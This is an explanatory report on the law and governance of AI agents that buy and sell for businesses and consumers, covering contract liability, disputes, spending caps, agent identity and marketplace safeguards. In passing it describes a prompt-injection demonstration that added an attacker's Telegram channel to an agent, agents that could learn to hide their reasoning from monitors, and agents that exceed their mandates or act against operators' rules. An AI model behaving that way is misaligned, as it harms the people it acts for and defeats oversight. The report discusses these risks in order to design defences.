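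The majority of the judges held that the programs had made valid contracts, although no person knew of them at the time. Quoine's terms described completed orders as irreversible, so it had broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing them. The customers' mistake did not help Quoine, because it concerned how reliably the exchange worked, not a term of the trades, and because B2C2 had not known of it. B2C2's program was deterministic (it always gave the same output for the same input), so the judges examined what its programmer knew. They asked whether he had known that only a mistaken trader would accept his price, and had intended to profit from that. They found that he had mainly wanted to protect B2C2 against unexpected events.

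This test is hard to apply to a language model, which can answer the same message in different ways. Perhaps nobody at the supplier chose to ask $60 for 100 gloves. If the supplier had instructed its agent to ask ten times the usual price and see who accepted, the clinic would have a strong case. The majority also counted anything the person running a program learned before the contract was made, so the clinic could also have a case if the supplier had already received complaints about the price and left its agent running. But if the agent chose $60 by itself, the supplier may have had no guilty knowledge. The court did not have to rule on such a program, and the trial judge had expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

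One judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. His test was what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, and he pointed out that B2C2 had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". In his view, people who use computers to trade don't accept every absurd result. The majority objected that the traders had chosen a system with no final human check, so a court should not add one afterwards. Their rule makes automated trades more certain, but it can leave one side with a huge windfall. Mance's test suits language models better because it doesn't depend on what a programmer was thinking. It would probably help the clinic, since any glove supplier would recognise $60 for 100 gloves as an error.

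UNCITRAL offers countries an optional rule close to Mance's. Under it, one side can't rely on an action by the other's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected that action and the first side knew, or should have known, this. The clinic could argue that it had no reason to expect a purchase at ten times the normal price and that the supplier should have realised this. In the original case, the supplier could not easily use the rule to disown its agent's claim about the box. The clinic had no reason to be suspicious, because $60 is a normal price for 1,000 gloves.

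### When a company's agent gives wrong information

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for what its chatbot tells customers is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

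The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Such a claim requires a customer to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 for flights that would have cost $979.48 with the reduction, and received the difference of $650.88. For the clinic, the difference would be $1,200 − $120 = $1,080.

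The ruling is weak authority, however. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal is not a court, and the legal scholar Hedley calls the tribunal's analysis rather superficial in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024). Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked. It also tried to rely on the terms of its tariff without producing them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a well-written disclaimer would have protected the airline. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

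The customer in the tribunal's case was also a person reading a chatbot's answer, rather than another company's agent. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. A court might expect more of a clinic whose agent could have opened the product page in a second and found that the box held 100 gloves.

### Who can recover the loss

If the clinic wins, the supplier has to refund $1,080, although it may think somebody else was to blame. Suppose a software company provides the supplier's agent, which runs on another company's model. The model misread the stock list, and the software company did not check its output. The marketplace where the sale took place has no separate field for the number of gloves in a box, which made the error harder to spot. The clinic had also given its own agent a total budget but no maximum price per glove.

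The supplier could try to recover its money from the others, but each has a defence. The model maker can argue that all models sometimes misread things and that it told its customers to check. The software company may have limited its liability by contract. If that limit is one month's fee of $100, the supplier bears the other $980, even if the software company could most easily have prevented the error. UNCITRAL's model law covers the two sides of a contract and leaves claims against the companies that supply their systems to other law.

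The clinic's position is worse if the wrong number came from the marketplace's catalogue and the supplier knew nothing about it. The majority in *Quoine* gave the example of a buyer who accepts a seller's offer because of a falsehood told by somebody else, and could not see how that would undo the contract with the innocent seller. By this reasoning, the clinic would still have to pay the supplier and would have to claim from the marketplace. Marketplaces often exclude such claims in their terms, as Quoine's exchange did for its users' losses.

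The European Union has made it easier to claim compensation from software makers, but only for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it is installed on a device or runs in the cloud. National laws must apply the new rules to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, an injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases it can presume that a defect exists. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and that could include the company that trained the model. Free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

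None of this helps the clinic, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, not for a purely financial loss such as overpaying. If a defective agent ordered latex gloves instead of latex-free ones and a patient had a severe allergic reaction, she could claim from the agent's maker, but she would have to show that the defect caused her injury. The European Commission also proposed rules to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew them in 2025.

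### Disputing the payment

If the clinic paid by card, it may be able to avoid a lawsuit by asking its bank for a chargeback, which takes the payment back from the seller. The clinic can't plausibly call the payment unauthorised, because it had allowed its agent to spend up to $1,500, and a signed mandate would prove this. It can argue that the goods did not match their description if it kept the message about 1,000 gloves. But that argument fails if the clinic's own agent misread an accurate listing, because the clinic received what the supplier had described.

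"Building Trust in Agentic Commerce", a paper by six banks that the Greek outlet Infocom reports on, proposes five principles for such disputes: transparency, security, privacy and data, freedom of choice, and interoperability. The banks are ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest. The paper covers only consumers' payments to merchants, which excludes the clinic's purchase, but a consumer buying gloves could have the same dispute. Consumers are unsure whom to complain to when an agent buys the wrong thing, and merchants fear more chargebacks for reasons they can't control.

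The banks want everyone involved in a purchase to take part in resolving disputes, so that liability reflects who introduced the risks and errors. They also want investigators to be able to check records of the customer's instructions, identity and intentions. Under this approach, the software company might have to repay the supplier, because its agent misread the stock list. Companies would then have a reason to fix the errors they introduce.

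The approach is harder to apply when several errors combine and none is clearly decisive, as here and in the server order. A card network also has no direct power over a model maker that has no contract with it. The banks themselves would pay less often if liability fell on whoever introduced the error, since most errors arise elsewhere. The principles are voluntary and have no timetable, though the banks plan a second paper on putting them into practice.

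Payment companies began accepting cards online before they had good ways to prevent fraud, which led to chargebacks and years of disputes over liability, according to *Banks need to be at the table*, an opinion article in American Banker. The article argues that agent payments are following the same course.

### Whether the legal framework exists

In its report on Project Deal, a market it ran in its office, Anthropic wrote that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". Legal IT Insider repeated the claim in the headline of its article *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*. The article discussed an agent that had bought its user a snowboard like the one he already owned. It asked whether the agent had exceeded its mandate, and whether the deploying organisation, the AI provider or the person who wrote the instructions should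 bear such losses.

Anthropic's claim goes too far as a statement about contracts, because existing law does provide an answer, though it may seem harsh. If the snowboard deal had been an ordinary sale, the law would probably have held the buyer to it, because he had let the agent choose and the seller had no reason to know that he already had a snowboard. UNCITRAL's drafters likewise assumed that countries could apply their existing rules to unexpected actions by automated systems. Some of them thought a special rule could do harm by interfering with national contract law, so the drafters made theirs optional.

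Anthropic is closer to right about what happens after a deal goes wrong. The drafters acknowledged that an AI system's output can be hard to explain or trace to a person's intention, and a claim based on what somebody knew requires doing both. Many disputes will also be too small to be worth taking to court. Deals in the office market averaged about $22. Stewart Gloster and colleagues argue that companies still need ways to resolve disputes between automated systems and to decide who is accountable when those systems reach conflicting conclusions.

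Companies can settle some of this in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms, written for the European Law Institute in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The institute has not yet approved the draft, which covers only sales between businesses. The clinic and the supplier could adopt such terms before their agents first traded, but a consumer whose assistant buys from a shop once will usually have to accept terms written by the shop or the assistant's maker.

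## Identity, limits and shared rules as means of control

Contracts and courts mostly settle who pays after a bad deal. Other measures can prevent the deal or limit the loss. A company acting alone can restrict only its own agent, while a marketplace can set rules for every agent that trades there. When agents meet outside any marketplace, their owners depend on public systems for identity and reputation.

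### Limits a company can set alone

Suppose a chain of bicycle shops uses an agent to buy spare parts. A fault in the stock system makes every shelf look empty, and the agent starts ordering as fast as it can. It can make at most 50 purchases an hour, and the company caps each one at $200. If an employee stops the agent after 30 minutes, it has made at most 25 purchases and spent at most $5,000.

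In general, the most that n copies of an agent can spend is

n × r × t × c

where r is the number of purchases each copy makes per hour, t is the number of hours before someone stops them, and c is the cap on each purchase. If the chain runs 100 copies, one for each shop, the same half hour could cost $500,000 without any purchase breaking the $200 limit. The company therefore also needs a cap on total spending. These are the most that the agents could spend in the half hour under different caps:

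| Caps | One copy | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| $200 per purchase | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| $200 per purchase and $2,000 a day for each copy | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| $200 per purchase and $10,000 a day for all copies together | $5,000 | $10,000 |

A shared cap can fail if the copies check it at the same moment. With $1,000 left, each of the 100 copies finds enough money for a $200 purchase, and together they spend $20,000. The program that enforces the cap has to reserve the money for each purchase before approving it. This program should be ordinary software, since a language model can misread a limit or follow a planted instruction to ignore it. Reid and colleagues also recommend limiting how many copies can run, giving each an expiry time, and making sure that shutting down an agent also stops any agents it has started. Even then, a cap on purchases doesn't cover every commitment, since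 a $50 order can tie the chain to two years of monthly payments.

Giving an agent narrow authority limits other kinds of damage. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency, warns against the common practice of giving an agent a person's own password. The supplier's records then show that an employee placed the order, and the agent can do anything she can. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that runs it. The bicycle chain could issue a credential each morning that lets the agent order parts from four suppliers and expires in the evening. Anyone who copies an ordinary access token can use it, but some systems also make the agent prove it holds a secret key, so a stolen token is useless without that key.

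These restrictions can fail if the company leaves other credentials within the agent's reach. NIST warns that an agent pursuing a broad goal may find and use a forgotten password. Even with valid permission, an agent can order the wrong brake pads.

The company can also decide whom its agent may deal with. Reid and colleagues recommend a policy that states which outside agents the company's agent may trade with, how large the trades may be, what proof of identity is required and when the agent should withdraw. The chain could allow orders of up to $50 from a new supplier and larger ones after a few good deliveries. The policy also has to cover the channels through which the agent receives messages. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used a prompt injection to add a new chat channel to an OpenClaw agent, which then took messages from an attacker's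 bot on Telegram. A list of permitted channels could block this attack. But a list of approved suppliers keeps out cheaper newcomers, and it doesn't help if someone compromises an approved supplier's agent.

Human approval can catch bad orders that satisfy every rule, if people have time to review them. If an agent made 50 purchases an hour and a manager took a minute to review each one, she would spend 50 minutes of every hour on them. If the agent asked only about new suppliers and unusual amounts, say one purchase in ten, she would need five minutes. But 100 copies of the agent would still create 500 minutes of work an hour, which would take nine people.

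NIST compares the effect of too many approval requests to an attack in which criminals send login prompts until the victim approves one without thinking. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and having agents slow down when the queue grows too long. They also suggest planting bad requests among the real ones. A manager who approves 8 of 20 planted orders is catching only 60% of them. NIST also mentions a "flight plan" that a person approves in advance, so the agent can act without asking until it needs to depart from the plan. This suits routine orders, but a plan loose enough to avoid constant questions may also permit mistakes.

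### Rules a marketplace can set

None of these limits would have helped the server seller discover that the buyer's software used "accepted" to mean only "received". A marketplace can define such words for everyone and reject messages that don't follow the agreed format. Companies may still interpret a definition differently, so Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents restate the terms before a sale becomes binding. If the buyer's summary reads "awaiting approval" and the seller's reads "order placed", a program can stop the sale. A clearance period, during which either side can still cancel, gives people time to catch mismatches the program misses, though it is less suitable for perishable goods such as fresh fish than for servers.

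A shared log would help settle the disputes that remain. Each company signs the record of what its own agent did, and all of them use the same order number. Each entry can contain a code computed from the entry before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the code in the next one. A signature shows that a company stands by its record, but the record may still be false or incomplete. If the buyer's log contains a message that the seller's lacks, an investigator knows where to look. The companies have to agree on who may open the log, since it contains prices and customer data. Card networks already provide part of such a record. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides see that an agent made the purchase.

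Joint testing can reveal failures that no company can find alone. The marketplace runs a copy of its system with pretend money, and companies connect their real agents to it. Testers can delay replies, send contradictory stock figures, or plant an instruction in one agent and see whether it reaches the others. Companies may be reluctant to take part, because repeated test deals could show competitors how their agents bargain. The marketplace may therefore have to make tests a condition of entry and keep the transcripts secret. An agent may also behave differently if it can tell that the money isn't real.

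A company without access to joint tests can test its agent only against imitation counterparties it builds itself. The competition that produced Inject+Voss suggests that independent entrants are worth the effort, because people who want to win look for attacks that an agent's own engineers may not think of.

Once trading starts, the marketplace can look for patterns across many companies. If 1% of orders normally lead to a complaint, a seller with 300 orders should get about three, so 30 complaints would be a clear warning. Companies can share such patterns without sharing customers' details, as 13 banks did in a 2025 fraud-detection trial by the payment network Swift.

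Price collusion is hard to detect because matching prices are weak evidence of it. Reid and colleagues want marketplaces to make companies monitor their pricing agents' written reasoning and share the results. This has to be compulsory because the companies profit from high prices. But if a company trains its agent to avoid setting off alarms, the agent may learn to hide its reasoning instead of competing.

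Monitoring is of little use unless someone can act on it in time. Reid and colleagues describe a market in which one energy retailer lowers its price slightly and many customers' agents switch to it at once. The retailer raises its price because of the surge, and the agents all move to the next-cheapest retailer, which then raises its price too. A circuit breaker could first slow the switching and then, if that failed, pause it. With a limit of 500 switches an hour, 10,000 customers would take 20 hours to move instead of a few seconds, so the retailers would have time to respond.

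However, some of those customers would pay the higher price for most of a day, and a limit set too low would protect retailers from ordinary competition. A retailer might also deliberately trigger a pause to stop its customers from leaving. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the exact triggers of some circuit breakers secret so that agents can't exploit them.

Some shared resources need rationing instead. If assistants reserve tables at several restaurants and cancel all but one at the last minute, each user gets more choice, but soon nobody can find a table. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a set of simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared resources such as a fishery. Given neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly, although they could have used it sustainably. An assistant that reserved only one table would put its own user at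 a disadvantage, so the booking platform has to limit reservations for everyone, perhaps by charging for each one.

Many agents take the first proposal to arrive, so a marketplace can also influence their choices by holding all proposals until a deadline and then delivering them together in random order. Suppose five sellers offer the same brake pads at $50, $52, $54, $56 and $58, and the most expensive seller replies fastest. An agent that takes the first proposal pays $58. If the marketplace collects and shuffles the proposals, an agent that takes the first one listed pays $54 on average, and an agent that compares them all pays $50. Sealed offers would also make it harder for sellers to notice when a rival undercuts them, which weakens tacit collusion.

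Shuffling the offers treats sellers more fairly but doesn't make the agent compare them. The agents in Allouah and colleagues' shop still favoured certain positions when they saw a plain list. The marketplace could sort the offers by price, though sellers might then advertise a low price and add fees later.

Reid and colleagues report almost no tests of the marketplace rules they recommend. Results from simulated shops with warrants and reputation are encouraging, but a marketplace could learn more by applying a new rule to a random half of its orders and comparing prices, complaints and returns across the two halves.

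### Trust between strangers

Outside a marketplace, an agent may have to judge a stranger by its messages alone. Reid and colleagues cite two experiments that show the risk. In WOLF, a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, although the two sides are roughly even when competent people play. In the other experiment, adding one persuasive adversary to a debate between agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

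In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues argue for shared systems outside the agents. These systems would link actions to agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and help people detect and undo harm.

To make an agent's identity verifiable, an organisation that both sides trust could check that the agent belongs to the bicycle chain and sign a digital credential confirming it. When the agent presents this credential to a new supplier, the supplier sends back a random number, which the agent signs with the secret key that matches the credential. An impostor who has copied the credential doesn't have the key, and can't reuse an old signature because the number is new each time.

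Technical standards for agent credentials exist, but Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted issuer. They compare the gap to the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free certificates automatically. A commercial platform has no incentive to issue credentials to agents it doesn't control, and nobody can make the owner of a self-hosted agent obtain one. Cancelling a credential is also hard, because the issuer can't notify every stranger who might see it. Short expiry times reduce this problem, but they require an agent that works for months to keep renewing its credential. Like a signed agent card, a valid credential doesn't guarantee that the owner is honest.

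A registry can list agents with their credentials, and a reputation system can add a record of their past deals. Both become unreliable if one person can create many identities, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Suppose a supplier has 20 genuine ratings that average 2.5 out of 5, and it creates s false customers that each give it a 5. Its average becomes

(20 × 2.5 + 5s)/(20 + s)

which reaches 4.5 with 80 false customers. If the system accepts ratings only from buyers, the supplier can sell to itself. With a 5% marketplace fee, 80 sales of $10 cost it only $40, because the rest of the money comes back. But if every identity has to belong to a verified owner and each owner gets one vote, the 80 ratings count as one and the average rises only to 2.6. This works as long as verified owners are expensive to fake, since a determined supplier could register shell companies. On Moltbook,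 counting owners instead of agents would have reduced 1.5 million votes to about 17,000.

A supplier can also use a genuine record to cheat. It might fill 50 small orders honestly, then take payment for a $20,000 order and disappear. A buyer can limit this risk by increasing its orders slowly. Reid and colleagues also suggest smart contracts, programs that carry out a promise automatically, for example by holding a payment until a parcel arrives. Such a program can check a delivery record, but it can't verify that the brake pads in the parcel are genuine. When reputation systems use language models to summarise reviews, the summaries also tend to give praise more weight than criticism.

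If a failure spreads across several marketplaces and registries, no operator can stop it alone, because each can halt only its own service. The operators need a way to coordinate a wider halt. Reid and colleagues add that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for interrupting business.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) discusses another approach, which is to keep agents' dealings partly separate from the human economy. For example, delivery companies could give their agents daily credits to bid for charging points. If the agents bid absurdly, they would waste credits instead of money, and the operator could start again the next day. The separation would weaken if companies began selling credits for cash, and agents would still have to spend real money on goods such as brake pads. The paper also proposes "mission economies" that direct agents towards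 collective goals, but Reid and colleagues note that nobody has deployed these at scale.

### What governments and standards bodies have published

NIST has begun work on some of the missing standards. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues) proposed a project to show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents. Later that month, NIST launched a wider initiative to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

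The proposal drew more than 600 responses, and on 27 October NIST published ten design principles based on them, Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports. Under these principles, people should be able to trace every agent to whoever launched it, its access should be minimal and temporary, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST concedes that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten. It plans a practice guide with worked examples, but in mid-November it was still collecting comments to decide the project's scope, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, shows. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies now have to use for AI.)

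According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the original proposal doesn't aim to manage access for outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may. It would therefore help the bicycle chain manage its own agent more than check a stranger's. The October principles cover consumers as well as businesses, but NIST considers consumer agents harder because a shop has little control over their identities. If a user has shared her password with an agent, the shop may not know that an agent is visiting.

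According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST and two US security agencies also issued ten voluntary practices in October for handling incidents in which agents act against their operators' rules. The agencies recommend, for example, that developers confirm they have contained an agent before it resumes work. The practices apply to training and evaluation, so they are more relevant to an incident like the Hugging Face attack than to a disputed purchase.

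Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before deployment, make people accountable for the agent, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. The guidance creates no new legal duties. Much of it concerns an organisation's own agents, which are the easiest to control.

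Goemans and colleagues note that the code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires developers to monitor their models after release. This monitoring might reveal that a model often misreads quantities, but it wouldn't normally give the developer both companies' records of a deal. In addition to rules for models, Goemans and colleagues want separate governance for how people delegate to agents and how agents interact.

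### Privacy, power and binding rules

Making agents traceable would help fraud victims, but it would also help shops track their customers. A shop that recognises a customer's agent can look up what she paid last time and raise its price towards the most she would pay. One compromise is for the issuer of her agent's credential to know her name while each shop sees a different pseudonym and proof that she can pay. A court could order the issuer to reveal her name in a dispute. But the issuer would then hold a valuable list of people and their agents, and she couldn't carry a good record from one shop to the next unless the issuer linked her pseudonyms. The case for privacy is weaker for sellers, since a business that takes money from strangers should expect to identify itself. It therefore seems reasonable to set stricter rules for sellers' agents than for consumers'.

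An operator with strong control over a marketplace could abuse that control. The common log that helps the operator settle disputes also shows it what each seller charges each buyer, which is useful if the operator sells competing products. Keeping the triggers for circuit breakers secret makes the breakers harder for agents to exploit, but it also makes it harder for a suspended seller to prove that the operator treated it unfairly. No company lost its livelihood when the operator of AI Village banned o3 after months of invented information, but a ban from a large marketplace could close a small business. The owner should therefore get written reasons and an appeal to someone independent. Competition between marketplaces would also limit abuse, although a seller banned for fraud could move to another marketplace unless the operators shared their records.

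NIST intends to coordinate industry more than command it, but Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* expects the agency's guidance to become a de facto standard. Voluntary standards should work well for measures that protect the company adopting them, such as spending caps, but they work badly when others get most of the benefit, as with the filter against prompt injections or a rule against collusion.

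Binding rules can fix this, but they could also commit companies to immature technology. Requiring all ten of NIST's principles by law would be hard, because NIST concedes that current technology falls short of them. According to Mynavi News, the Mitsubishi Research Institute wants Japanese companies to gain experience by taking controlled risks instead of waiting, and asks the government to make the law more predictable. A law could serve both aims by requiring sellers to identify themselves, keep records and be able to stop their agents, while leaving the technical methods to standards bodies. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they warn that identity systems and shared circuit breakers may become expensive or impossible to add once agents operate at scale.
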